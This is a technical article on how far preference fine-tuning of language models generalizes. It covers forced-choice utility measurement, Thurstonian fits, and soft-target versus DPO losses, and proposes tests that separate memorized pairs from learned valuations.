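# How far preference fine-tuning generalizes: from trained choices to new outcomes, open answers and actions

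## Forced choices, fitted utilities and the question of generalization

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model further to make its choices match a target, such as the opinions of one person or of a panel of citizens. The training data consists of comparisons, either questions that ask which of two outcomes is better or pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. It is easy to check whether the model then gives the trained answers, but much harder to find out whether the change extends to outcomes that the training never mentioned, appears in essays or in decisions with consequences, and persists after further training for another purpose.

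In this work, saying that a model prefers x to y means only that it picks x more often than y when it has to choose between them. Researchers can measure that without settling whether the model wants anything.

### The forced-choice format

An outcome is a short text that describes a state of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". A forced choice sets two outcomes side by side and accepts only "A" or "B" as the answer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, the paper from which much later work borrows its format, put 500 outcomes to 23 language models in this way. Slightly reworded, one of their prompts runs:

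> Which of these two states of the world would you prefer?
> Option A: You receive $3,000.
> Option B: You receive a car.
> Respond with only "A" or "B".

Earlier studies gave models questionnaires written for people. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that the results shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the layout of the answer options. A forced choice between two options doesn't require the model to apply a rating scale consistently across questions, and the experimenter can swap the options to test whether their position affects the answer.

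The order of the options can change a model's answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as a sign of indifference. On their reading, the model has to answer with one letter and defaults to "A" when it prefers neither outcome. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" when its preference was unclear. Averaging the answers from both orders turns such a default into an even split. Across many models, fits to the averaged data also better predicted choices left out of the fitting, which supports the indifference reading.

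The other reason for asking more than once is that a language model normally draws its answer at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield "A" one time and "B" the next. Mazeika and colleagues took ten answers in each order and recorded the share of the twenty that went to x. A model that always picks the first option gets 50%, and one that picks x nine times when it is first and seven times when it is second gets 80%. Twenty answers give an imprecise measure, since the share moves in steps of five percentage points and the standard error for an evenly split pair is about eleven. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities for "A" and "B" can use those instead of sampling.

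A forced choice requires an answer even where a person might refuse to give one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models respond "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. Between 48% and 100% of responses were neutral, depending on the model. Repeated sampling of a forced choice can reveal indifference, which appears as a share near 50%, but it can't reveal when a model would have answered "Depends" because the question lacks context.

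### The Thurstonian model

All this questioning produces a list of pairs with a percentage beside each. To turn the list into numbers for single outcomes, researchers fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome o as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The mean stands for how highly the outcome ranks, and the variance for how much its standing wobbles from one comparison to the next. The model picks x over y whenever the draw for x comes out higher. If the two draws are independent, their difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability that this difference exceeds zero is

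$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right), \qquad d = \mu(x)-\mu(y), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}$$

Here d is the difference of the means, s is the square root of the sum of the variances, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x.

Suppose that x has mean 1, y has mean 0, and both variances are 1. The quotient of the difference of the means and the root of the summed variances is 1/√2, or about 0.707. Φ(0.707) is about 0.76, so the formula predicts that the model picks x about 76% of the time. Equal means would give 50%, and means 2 apart would give 92%. Larger variances move the prediction closer to 50%, so means 1 apart with both variances at 4 would give 64%. Some papers, including *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), fix every variance at 1, which makes the quotient always the difference of the means divided by √2.

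The formula also predicts choices between pairs that the model was never asked to compare. If x's mean utility is 1 above y's and y's is 1 above z's, with all variances at 1, the model should choose x over z 92% of the time. Researchers can test this by asking the model to choose between x and z.

They need such predictions because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of its 144 scenarios, with ten queries for each. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs, and queried 8,965 of them, roughly 7%. Their procedure fits the model to random pairs first. It then favours new pairs whose outcomes have close fitted means and few comparisons so far, since those answers are likely to be the most informative. Each outcome averages about 36 comparisons, which may be why the coarse count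 of twenty answers per pair does little harm.

The fitted utility function is the set of numbers, one per outcome, that best predicts the model's pairwise choices; in the Thurstonian case these are the means. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, because adding 5 to every mean leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, as does doubling every mean and standard deviation. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) therefore standardizes utilities before comparing them across personas, the characters that a prompt tells the model to play, while Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of the outcome "no change" to zero. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning raises the same problem, because a rise in an outcome's raw utility is meaningful only if both fits use the same zero and unit.

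Researchers test a fit on pairs held out of it, counting how often the model favours the outcome with the higher mean utility. Mazeika and colleagues found an accuracy of 92.0% for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% when they fitted utilities to coin-flip answers. Across all their models, accuracy rose with general capability, correlating at about 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and found a mean accuracy of 94.4%, with no model below 88.9% in any of four domains.

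These figures measure how well the fitted utilities summarize the choices of an unaltered model. "Held-out" pairs here are pairs left out when fitting the utilities, whereas in work on fine-tuning they are pairs left out of the language model's training. A high score on one kind of held-out pair is not evidence of a high score on the other.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model contains billions of numbers, its weights, which turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, runs it on an example, measures how far the resulting probabilities are from the desired ones, and shifts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. It then repeats this with more examples. No single weight stores the rank of an option such as a kayak. Largely the same weights produce the model's essays and its computer code, so an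 adjustment made for one question can change the answers to others. The effect can also be limited to similar prompts, because a large model can learn a response that depends on the exact form of the prompt.

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give, and training makes that answer more probable. The target can also be a percentage. If 70% of a panel chooses option A, training moves the probability of "A" toward 70%, whether it starts higher or lower. Developers often reserve the name "preference fine-tuning" for a different procedure, which uses two answers to the same prompt and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on these pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to score answers as human judges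 would, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

The two procedures differ in practice in what a person has to supply. In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Many people who could not write a good one can still say which of the two they like better. The difference is smaller for choices between outcomes, because the whole answer is one letter. Both procedures count as preference fine-tuning in the broad sense when they are meant to make a model's choices match a target.

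### Reshaped preferences or retrained answers

The idea of applying this to a model's utilities dates from February 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit, proposed a research programme called "utility engineering". NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted a later version of their paper that year. The programme consists of utility analysis, which measures a model's utilities, and utility control, which intervenes to change them. The measured utilities motivated the work on control. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, a ranking that models tend to deny when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues proposed to rewrite such a utility function by training, with the votes of a simulated citizen assembly as the target.

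They claim that methods such as RLHF and DPO modify surface behaviour, whereas utility control aims to "directly reshape the underlying preference structures" that produce it. They base this partly on how well the utility functions fit and partly on evidence from inside the models. In larger models, a linear readout of the internal activations could recover much of the fitted utilities. GPT-4o's rankings also stayed nearly the same when the experimenters translated the questions into six other languages, relabelled the options or placed the question after long logs of software work. If one internal ranking produces all these answers, then changing it should change everything that depends on it.

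Fine-tuning on forced choices may not change that ranking. The part of the training that sets the target compares the model's probabilities of "A" and "B" with the panel's votes. A model can match those votes by acquiring a new ranking or by learning how to answer questions of this form. On the rival reading, only the latter happens, and the model's essays, advice and actions change little. The high accuracy of fitted utilities shows that the choices are far from random, but it doesn't establish which reading is right, because all the choices are answers to one kind of question.

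Some evidence from models without any such training favours the rival reading. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with those from the question alone. The broad order of 50 outcomes held, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another also varied, and for the median pair the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. This need not contradict the stability that Mazeika and colleagues report, because the software logs they added were irrelevant to the choice, whereas a writing task gives it a purpose. Trhlik and colleagues call fitted utilities "context-conditioned measurements". If that is right, fine-tuning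 on forced choices without context might change how a model ranks outcomes when asked the question alone, but not how it ranks them in other settings.

The prompts also do not describe the current state of the world. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that assumes cancer has already been cured may give a low utility to news of a cure. Training could therefore change a model's choice by changing what it assumes about the world, without changing how it ranks the outcomes themselves.

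### The order of the tests

The two readings lead to different predictions once the test question differs from the trained ones. For example, a model might be trained toward a panel's choices on US policy, with outcomes that include a carbon tax, a rise in interest rates and a government shutdown. Each successive test differs more from that training, and each must be run both before and after training because the model may already have agreed with the panel.

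1. New pairs. Training compared the carbon tax with the shutdown and the shutdown with the rate rise, but never the carbon tax with the rate rise. A correct answer to this held-out pair goes beyond memory for particular comparisons. A learned score for each of the three outcomes would still be enough to produce it.

2. New outcomes. Abolition of the federal death penalty appeared in no training comparison, so a list of learned scores has no entry for it. To choose as the panel would, the model needs some way of valuing outcomes by their content.

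3. New domains. The questions now concern money, animals or human lives. Testers need to know the panel's choices there too, or they can establish only that something moved.

4. Open answers. The model writes about the carbon tax in its own words. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found only a weak correlation between the values that five models expressed in short reactions and in long responses, so a shift in one-letter answers is a poor guide to a shift in essays.

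5. Actions. The model gives advice, spends a budget or carries out a task. In untrained comparisons of this sort, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) reports that preferences predicted donation advice but had mixed or no effects on task performance, and Zhou and Ackerman found that the promise of a preferred outcome did not improve a model's work.

6. Later training and prompting. Developers train models further for unrelated purposes, and users assign them roles. Fitted utilities differ from one persona to another even in a model that nobody has edited, according to *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, so a change that holds for the default assistant may disappear when a prompt calls up somebody else.

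Alongside any of the forced-choice tests, one can separately check whether the edited choices still obey the axioms of a coherent utility function. The tests are ordered by distance from the training data, but models need not fail in that order. For instance, training might shift the general character in which a model speaks, which would change its essays immediately even if it still chose wrongly on some held-out pairs.

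## Training a model toward target preferences

Preference fine-tuning starts from target preferences, one percentage for each question in the training set. Mazeika and colleagues obtained theirs from a simulated citizen assembly. They drew profiles of Americans from a 2023 Census Bureau survey, with age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state of residence, and randomly assigned each profile to be a Democrat or a Republican. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then answered each question as six of these citizens, and the share of the six votes that went to an outcome became its target. The role instructions ruled out far-left ideologies for Democrats and moderate ones for Republicans, so the simulated Republicans may have voted further from the centre than the Democrats.

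Six votes give a rough target. If 70% of all such citizens would choose A, the nearest results a panel of six can give are 67% (four votes) and 83% (five votes). The standard error of the panel's result is about 19 percentage points, and about 12% of such panels would vote unanimously for A. These errors largely cancel if the model learns something common to the many questions about an outcome, but a model that memorizes the answer to each pair also learns the errors.

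### The soft-target loss

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. The odds of "A" against "B" depend only on the difference between their logits, the gap g. A gap of 0 means even odds, 0.85 means 70 to 30, and 4.6 means 99 to 1.

The measure of error that training lowers is called the loss. For a question q on which a share p of the panel chose A, Mazeika and colleagues use the cross-entropy

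$$L_{\text{utility}} = -p\,\log P(A \mid q) - (1-p)\,\log P(B \mid q)$$

averaged over all training questions. It is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the panel's shares. The minimum is not zero, however. For a 70/30 vote it is about 0.61, so a loss curve that levels off well above zero need not mean that training has failed.

Suppose that the target is 0.7 and the model currently gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.6. Its gap is ln(0.4/0.6), about −0.41, while the gap that would match the panel is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is

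$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{utility}}}{\partial g} = P(A) - p = 0.4 - 0.7 = -0.3$$

The slope is negative, so raising the gap lowers the loss, and the update raises the gap. In a toy version that adjusts the gap directly with a step size of 1, the gap rises by 0.3, the probability of A rises to 0.47, and the next slope is −0.23. The steps shrink as the model nears the target. The slope is zero at 70% and positive above that, where training lowers the gap.

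With a hard label, which records only that A won, the target is 1 and the slope is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The slope never reaches zero, because no finite gap gives A a probability of exactly 1. Even at 99% it is −0.01, so the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues. This push toward certainty comes from replacing a divided vote with its majority, and it doesn't occur if each vote enters the training set as a separate example. Seven examples labelled A, each with a slope of −0.6, and three labelled B, each with a slope of 0.4, average −0.3, the same as one example with a soft target of 0.7.

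Thousands of updates on one-letter answers could also damage the model's other abilities, so Mazeika and colleagues add a second term to the loss. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. On texts x from Magpie-Pro-300k, a general collection of instructions and answers, they compare the hidden state of each layer l with that of the original model:

$$L_{\text{LM}} = \sum_{l} \left\lVert h^{l}(x) - h_{0}^{l}(x) \right\rVert^{2}$$

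Training minimizes the sum of the two terms. Mazeika and colleagues also freeze the output head, which converts the final hidden state into logits. Otherwise, changes to the head could alter the model's answers even if every hidden state stayed the same. They report that with the head frozen, the added term preserved the model's performance.

The same term may limit how far the new preferences spread. It raises the loss when training changes how the model handles ordinary requests, but not when the change affects only forced-choice prompts. The model's essays and advice are answers to ordinary requests, so the term may keep the new preferences from appearing in them. Training the same model with and without the term would show how much it limits the spread.

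### What DPO does with a divided vote

DPO has a different end point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a shortcut to the result of RLHF. RLHF maximizes a reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model before this training. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. DPO keeps β and the reference model.

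For one-letter answers the formula is short. Let g be the model's current gap, g_ref the reference model's gap on the same question, and Λ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the logistic function, which turns a gap into a probability. An example in which A is the chosen answer has the loss −log Λ(β(g − g_ref)). If a share p of the labels favours A and the rest favour B, the average loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -p\,\log \Lambda\big(\beta(g-g_{\text{ref}})\big) - (1-p)\,\log \Lambda\big(-\beta(g-g_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

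Its slope with respect to g is β[Λ(β(g − g_ref)) − p], which is zero when Λ(β(g − g_ref)) equals p. That happens when β(g − g_ref) equals ln(p/(1 − p)), a quantity known as the logit of p. The gap at the optimum is therefore

$$g^{*} = g_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The soft-target loss brings the gap to the logit of p. DPO instead divides that logit by β and adds the result to the model's starting gap. Rafailov and colleagues use a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. With p = 0.7 and β = 0.1, DPO adds about 8.5 to the gap, so a model that starts with a 40% probability on A ends at 99.97%. The following table gives the end points for the same starting probability.

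| Panel's share for A | Soft-target loss | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 55% | 55% | 50% | 83% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 99.97% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% | over 99.99% |

If the panel splits evenly, training leaves the model's preference unchanged, even if it began at 90%. Adjusting β does not solve the problem. A value of about 0.68 would move this model from 40% to the desired 70%, but pairs with other starting points or votes would each need their own value.

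The near certainty that DPO produces is usually an advantage for its intended purpose. Rafailov and colleagues give the example that a model should not affirm a misconception in half of its answers just because half of all people believe it. DPO also suits a developer who wants only the majority's choice, but it is unsuitable when the target includes how the panel was split.

RLHF has the same optimum if its reward model has learned the votes exactly. Both methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Thurstonian model. In Bradley–Terry, the probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. A 70/30 vote corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.85, but maximizing reward under a weak penalty makes the trained model choose the favored option almost every time.

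Giving each pair a single hard label makes this worse, because the logit of p is then infinite and the optimal probability of the rejected answer is zero whatever the value of β (*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, 2025). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims to increase the gap by a fixed, finite amount, 1/(2β). When β is 0.1, that amount is 5, which would still take a model from 40% to 99%.

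These end points assume that training runs until the loss stops falling, which may not happen. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that β also multiplies the slope of the loss, so a smaller β weakens both the penalty and the updates. He trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on a preference dataset with plain gradient descent at four values of β between 0.0005 and 0.01. The model hardly moved from the reference at the smallest β, where it should have moved furthest if β only set the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence peaked at a β of 0.002. Optimizers such as AdamW, which adapt the size of each step, partly hide the effect.

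In the 70/30 example with β at 0.1, the DPO slope starts at −0.02 and is still about −0.017 when the model reaches 70%. A run that stops early could therefore end near the panel's share for this pair, but only by accident. The loss curve is a poor guide to how far the model has moved, since Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergence from the reference differed several-fold. A more reliable check is to plot the model's probability of A against the panel's share across many questions. If the model has collapsed to certainty, its probabilities cluster near 0% and 100% even where the panel's shares fall in between. Accuracy against the panel's majority vote, which Mazeika and colleagues use for their trained model, can't detect a collapse because it counts 51% and 99.97% as the same answer.

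### Probability outside A and B

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, which is the same for probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 as for 0.007 and 0.003. In the second case, 99% of the probability is on tokens other than the two answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) finds that, for one-token answers, DPO can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected token, particularly when the output head represents them similarly. The probability may then go to tokens with an unrelated or opposite meaning. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves for a simplified model that some optima of the DPO loss put nearly all probability on answers absent from the training data. The soft-target loss does not have this weakness because it uses probabilities over the full vocabulary, so it rises whenever probability goes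 to a third token.

Some models put substantial probability on tokens other than the offered answers even before fine-tuning. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with a single letter. Llama 3.1 70B put roughly a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the offered letters, and the 8B version put about a tenth there. Most of the other open-weight models they tested (models whose weights are public) put almost none there. Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned the 8B model toward a chosen attitude to risk by minimizing the squared difference between a target gap and the gap between the two letters' logits. Because this loss depends only on the gap, it doesn't limit the probability on other tokens, so they added a penalty for that probability, along with several other terms. After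 fine-tuning, the probability on other tokens fell below 1%.

A tester can find this failure by adding up the probabilities of every token that spells A or B. Llama's vocabulary has seven such tokens for A, counting lower-case forms and forms with a leading space. Results are often reported as the probability of A divided by the sum for both letters, which hides the failure completely. In sampled answers, the failure appears as replies that are neither "A" nor "B".

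### Which procedure generalizes further

Developers might still prefer DPO or reinforcement learning if the change carried over better to new prompts. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, using equal amounts of data. DPO learned the trained answer format more slowly but did better when the test required a different format, and combining both losses generalized best. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), by contrast, supervised fine-tuning matched or exceeded reinforcement learning when the training data were suitable. This suggests that many reported failures were caused by narrow data rather than by the loss.

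Neither result comes from preferences between outcomes, and DPO's advantage in *Metis-SPECS* may not carry over to them. In that paper, supervised fine-tuning used only the chosen answers, while DPO used both the chosen and the rejected ones. In a forced choice, the chosen letter already identifies the rejected one, so DPO adds no information. The conclusion about narrow data seems more likely to apply, because forced-choice training sets can easily consist of thousands of questions in one format.

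### Choosing the questions

If each pair appears in only one order and the panel's favourite is option A in 60% of cases, a model can lower its loss by raising the probability of "A" everywhere, without learning anything about the outcomes. Training on both orders, with p as the target in one and 1 − p in the other, means that a general preference for "A" no longer lowers the loss. Testers can detect a preference for a position or label by offering the same outcome as both options, since any departure from 50% must then come from one of these. Buchanan and Foster did this with identical portfolios and found some preference for the first option in all but one of the open-weight models.

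Comparing the A-minus-B gap in the two orders separates the preference for an outcome from the preference for a letter. Suppose the gap is 1.5 when a carbon tax is option A and −0.5 when it is option B. Half the difference, 1.0, is the preference for the tax, and half the sum, 0.5, is the preference for the letter A. At its optimum, the soft-target loss removes the preference for A because it sets the gap in each order separately. DPO leaves that preference in place because its end point in each order starts from the reference model's gap, which includes the bias toward A.

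Training on both orders also changes how a model expresses indifference. After soft-target training on an evenly split vote, the model should give each letter 50% probability in either order, instead of defaulting to one letter. If only one order were tested before and after training, this would look like a change of preference.

Varying the wording and labels guards against a different failure, in which the model learns a response to one particular prompt. When this happens, the trained preferences weaken or vanish if the question is rephrased or the options are renamed "Red" and "Blue". Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings were stable, but this does not guarantee stability after preference fine-tuning, which acts directly on the tokens "A" and "B". Testing for this failure requires labels and phrasings that were not used in training.

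With a fixed number of questions, covering more outcomes leaves fewer questions about each one. Mazeika and colleagues used 373 outcomes and 10,196 training questions, so each outcome appeared in about 55 questions on average, while the questions covered at most 15% of the 69,378 possible pairs. If each outcome appeared only once or twice, each question would share outcomes with few others, and pair memorization would be an easy way to lower the loss. A sign of pair memorization is that the loss on trained pairs keeps falling while the loss on held-out pairs levels off or rises. With dozens of questions about each outcome, a single score for that outcome helps answer all of them. More pairs of the same outcomes make those scores more precise but add little information about how the panel would value an outcome that is not on the list.

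The choice of training pairs also matters. Buchanan and Foster used 2,048 ordinary pairs of portfolios, 2,048 in which one portfolio was plainly better, and 2,048 in which both had equal value under the target preferences. The model learns from the plainly better portfolios that more return and less risk are good, and from the equal-value pairs how much extra return makes up for a given increase in risk. Buchanan and Foster doubled the number of equal-value pairs for a target close to risk neutrality, where this rate was harder to determine. A developer working from opinion surveys has no formula for constructing such pairs, but can look for questions on which the panel splits evenly, if the panel is large enough to tell a real split from noise.

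### Adapters and reasoning

Mazeika and colleagues trained all of the model's weights except the output head. Buchanan and Foster instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction, called an adapter, to some of the network's matrices. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin matrices for a rank-16 correction contain only 131,072 in total. Buchanan and Foster's two training runs took 0.89 and 2.49 hours.

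An adapter limits how training can change the model, which helps protect its other abilities. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly for comparison. Full training is less restricted and can do more harm to performance on unrelated tasks. It is unclear from the two projects which approach makes preferences generalize further, because the projects also differ in their losses, data and targets.

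Training on a single-letter answer is harder with models that write out their reasoning before they choose, because the letter almost always matches the conclusion of the reasoning. To choose A 70% of the time, such a model would have to write reasoning that favours A about 70% of the time. Applying the soft-target loss only to the final letter could instead teach the model to answer "A" after arguing for B.

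Training on immediate answers avoids this conflict but leaves the reasoning untrained. If the model still argues from its old values when it reasons before answering, its choices may revert. Buchanan and Foster therefore limit their claims to the default preference a model shows before it reasons, and leave open whether that preference persists through longer reasoning. For the same reason, any model trained only on immediate answers needs to be tested both with and without reasoning.

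## Separating new pairs from new outcomes

The obvious test after training is to ask the model questions that were not in the training set and count how often its choices match the panel's. The score's meaning depends on whether those questions contain new outcomes or only new pairings of outcomes from the training set.

### Four things that training may have produced

Pair memorization is the narrowest result of preference fine-tuning. The model learns, for example, that the panel prefers a rise in interest rates to a government shutdown, but its answers to all other questions don't change.

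If the model has learned a score for each trained outcome, it can choose between any two of them by comparing their scores, even if that pair never appeared in training. These scores don't help it judge an outcome that wasn't in training.

A general valuation rule assigns value to an outcome's features, such as its cost to households or the power it gives the federal government, so it also applies to outcomes that did not appear in training.

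A character shift changes the kind of speaker the model presents itself as. A model that has come to answer like a cautious small-town conservative will answer questions about the death penalty and school uniforms as that character would, whether or not the panel shares those opinions.

| Test | Pair memorization | Per-outcome scores | General valuation rule | Character shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
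| Held-out pairs | No change | Panel's answer | Panel's answer | The character's answer, usually close to the panel's |
| Held-out outcomes | No change | No change between two new outcomes | Panel's answer | The character's answer |
| New domains | No change | No change | Change where the same considerations apply | Broad change, even on matters far from the training data |
| Coherence of all choices | Trained and untrained answers conflict | Coherent among trained outcomes, with new ones misplaced beside them | Coherent | As coherent as the character |
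| Open answers | No change | Little change, and only on trained outcomes | New arguments and conclusions | New opinions and a new manner |
| Actions | No change | Change only where a trained outcome is at stake | Change in line with the rule | Change in line with the character |
| Other roles and later training | Lost if the wording changes | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Lost when a prompt assigns another character |

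These predictions are for pure cases, and a real model may combine several of them. The line between per-outcome scores and a general rule is also less sharp in a neural network than in the table. The network computes an outcome's value from the words describing it instead of looking it up in a list, so training on "a national carbon tax" will probably also shift the value of "a levy on greenhouse gas emissions", and perhaps that of a fuel duty a little. The shift should then shrink as new outcomes become less like the trained ones, and a tester can plot it against that similarity.

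### A toy case with five outcomes

In this hypothetical example, three outcomes occur in training (a rate rise, a carbon tax and a shutdown) and two do not (a higher minimum wage and abolition of the federal death penalty). The table below gives their mean utilities, with every variance set to 1. The last column describes a stereotypical conservative, a character that training might bring out by accident.

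| Outcome | Model before training | Panel | Stock conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate rise | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carbon tax | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shutdown | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Higher minimum wage | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Abolition of the death penalty | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Five outcomes make ten pairs. Training uses two of these pairs, the carbon tax against the shutdown and the rate rise against the shutdown, and succeeds completely on both. The Thurstonian formula gives the probability that the model picks the first outcome in each row. A model that had learned a perfect general rule would match the panel's column.

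| Comparison | Before | Panel | Pair memorization | Per-outcome scores | Character shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax over shutdown (trained) | 92% | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Rate rise over shutdown (trained) | 76% | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Rate rise over carbon tax (held-out pair) | 24% | 76% | 24% | 76% | 76% |
| Rate rise over abolition (one new outcome) | 24% | 92% | 24% | 50% | 98% |
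| Carbon tax over abolition (one new outcome) | 50% | 76% | 50% | 24% | 92% |
| Minimum wage over abolition (two new outcomes) | 50% | 92% | 50% | 50% | 76% |

The held-out pair exposes pair memorization, because a model that has memorized only the two trained answers still favours the carbon tax. The comparison between two new outcomes separates the remaining explanations, which the held-out pair cannot do. It stays at 50% if the model learned only per-outcome scores and rises to the panel's 92% if the model learned a general rule.

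Pooling pairs that contain one new outcome with pairs of two new outcomes can lead a tester to miss generalization or to find it where there is none. In the toy case with per-outcome scores, the model's support for the rate rise over abolition climbs from 24% to 50%, toward the panel's figure, but only because the rate rise's score has changed. The model has learned nothing about the death penalty. Its support for the carbon tax over abolition moves away from the panel's figure because the carbon tax's score has fallen. The toy case also assumes that the shutdown keeps its old utility. Training fixes only the differences among the three trained outcomes, so all three utilities could rise by 1 without altering any trained answer, which would shift every comparison between a trained outcome and a new one.

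Separating a character shift from a general rule requires questions on which the character and the panel disagree. In this example, the panel splits evenly between the rate rise and the minimum wage, while the stock conservative chooses the rate rise 92% of the time.

Nobody could infer a panel's views on the death penalty from its views on three other policies. A model can realistically learn a general rule only when training covers hundreds of varied outcomes.

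### The citizen-assembly experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind had that variety. Mazeika and colleagues started from 373 outcomes, drew 12,746 questions from the possible comparisons and had six simulated citizens vote on each. They used 80% of the questions (10,196) for training and the other 2,550 for testing. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, for two epochs (passes through the data), using the soft-target loss and the term that protects other abilities.

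The model's score was the share of test questions on which it preferred the same outcome as the majority of the six citizens. The score rose from 73.2% before training to 90.6% after, a net gain of about 444 questions. Each figure has a standard error below one percentage point, so the rise is too large to be due to chance.

The paper describes a split by question, which limits what the rise can show about new outcomes. Each outcome occurs in an average of about 68 of the 12,746 questions. If the split was random, the chance that all 68 landed in the test set is 0.2⁶⁸, or about 1 in 10⁴⁸. Even an outcome with only five questions would have had just a 0.03% chance of being absent from training. In practically every test question, then, the model had already trained on both outcomes, about 55 times each.

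A model that learned one score per outcome could produce such a result. The training set had about 27 questions for each score, which is plenty. Fitted utilities, which also assign one score to each outcome, predicted 92.1% of held-out policy choices in the seven models that Zhou and Ackerman examined. The comparison is indirect because those were the models' own choices rather than a panel's majority choices. Even so, it is hard to argue that 90.6% agreement requires more than a score for each outcome.

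Even memorization of pairs is harder to rule out than it first appears. By default, Mazeika and colleagues query 2N log₂ N pairs for N outcomes. For 373 outcomes the formula gives 6,373 pairs, and their 12,746 questions are exactly twice that. This suggests that they asked the citizens about each pair in both orders and counted the two versions as separate questions, though the paper doesn't say so. If so, a random split would have put the reversed version of about 80% of the test questions in the training set. A model could have answered these without scores by memorizing the votes and recognizing the reversed pairs. Two passes through ten thousand votes seem unlikely to produce that much memorization, but a split that kept both orders of each pair together would have removed the doubt.

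The experiment shows that soft-target training on about 10,000 questions can bring a small model's forced choices much closer to those of a simulated panel. Evidence about new outcomes has to come from studies that tested models on outcomes left out of training.

### Splitting by outcomes

To test new outcomes, an experimenter splits the outcomes into trained and held-out sets before forming any questions. Holding out a fraction h leaves (1 − h)² of all pairs with only trained outcomes, 2h(1 − h) with one new outcome, and h² with two. For the 373 outcomes in the citizen-assembly experiment, holding out a fifth means setting aside 75.

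| Type of pair | Possible pairs | Share | Expected number among 12,746 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes trained | 44,253 | 64% | 8,130 |
| One trained, one new | 22,350 | 32% | 4,106 |
| Both new | 2,775 | 4% | 510 |

Only questions of the first type can go into training, and some of those must be kept as held-out pairs, so the training set would have been at least a fifth smaller. But the experiment would have produced separate scores for held-out pairs, mixed pairs and pairs of two new outcomes.

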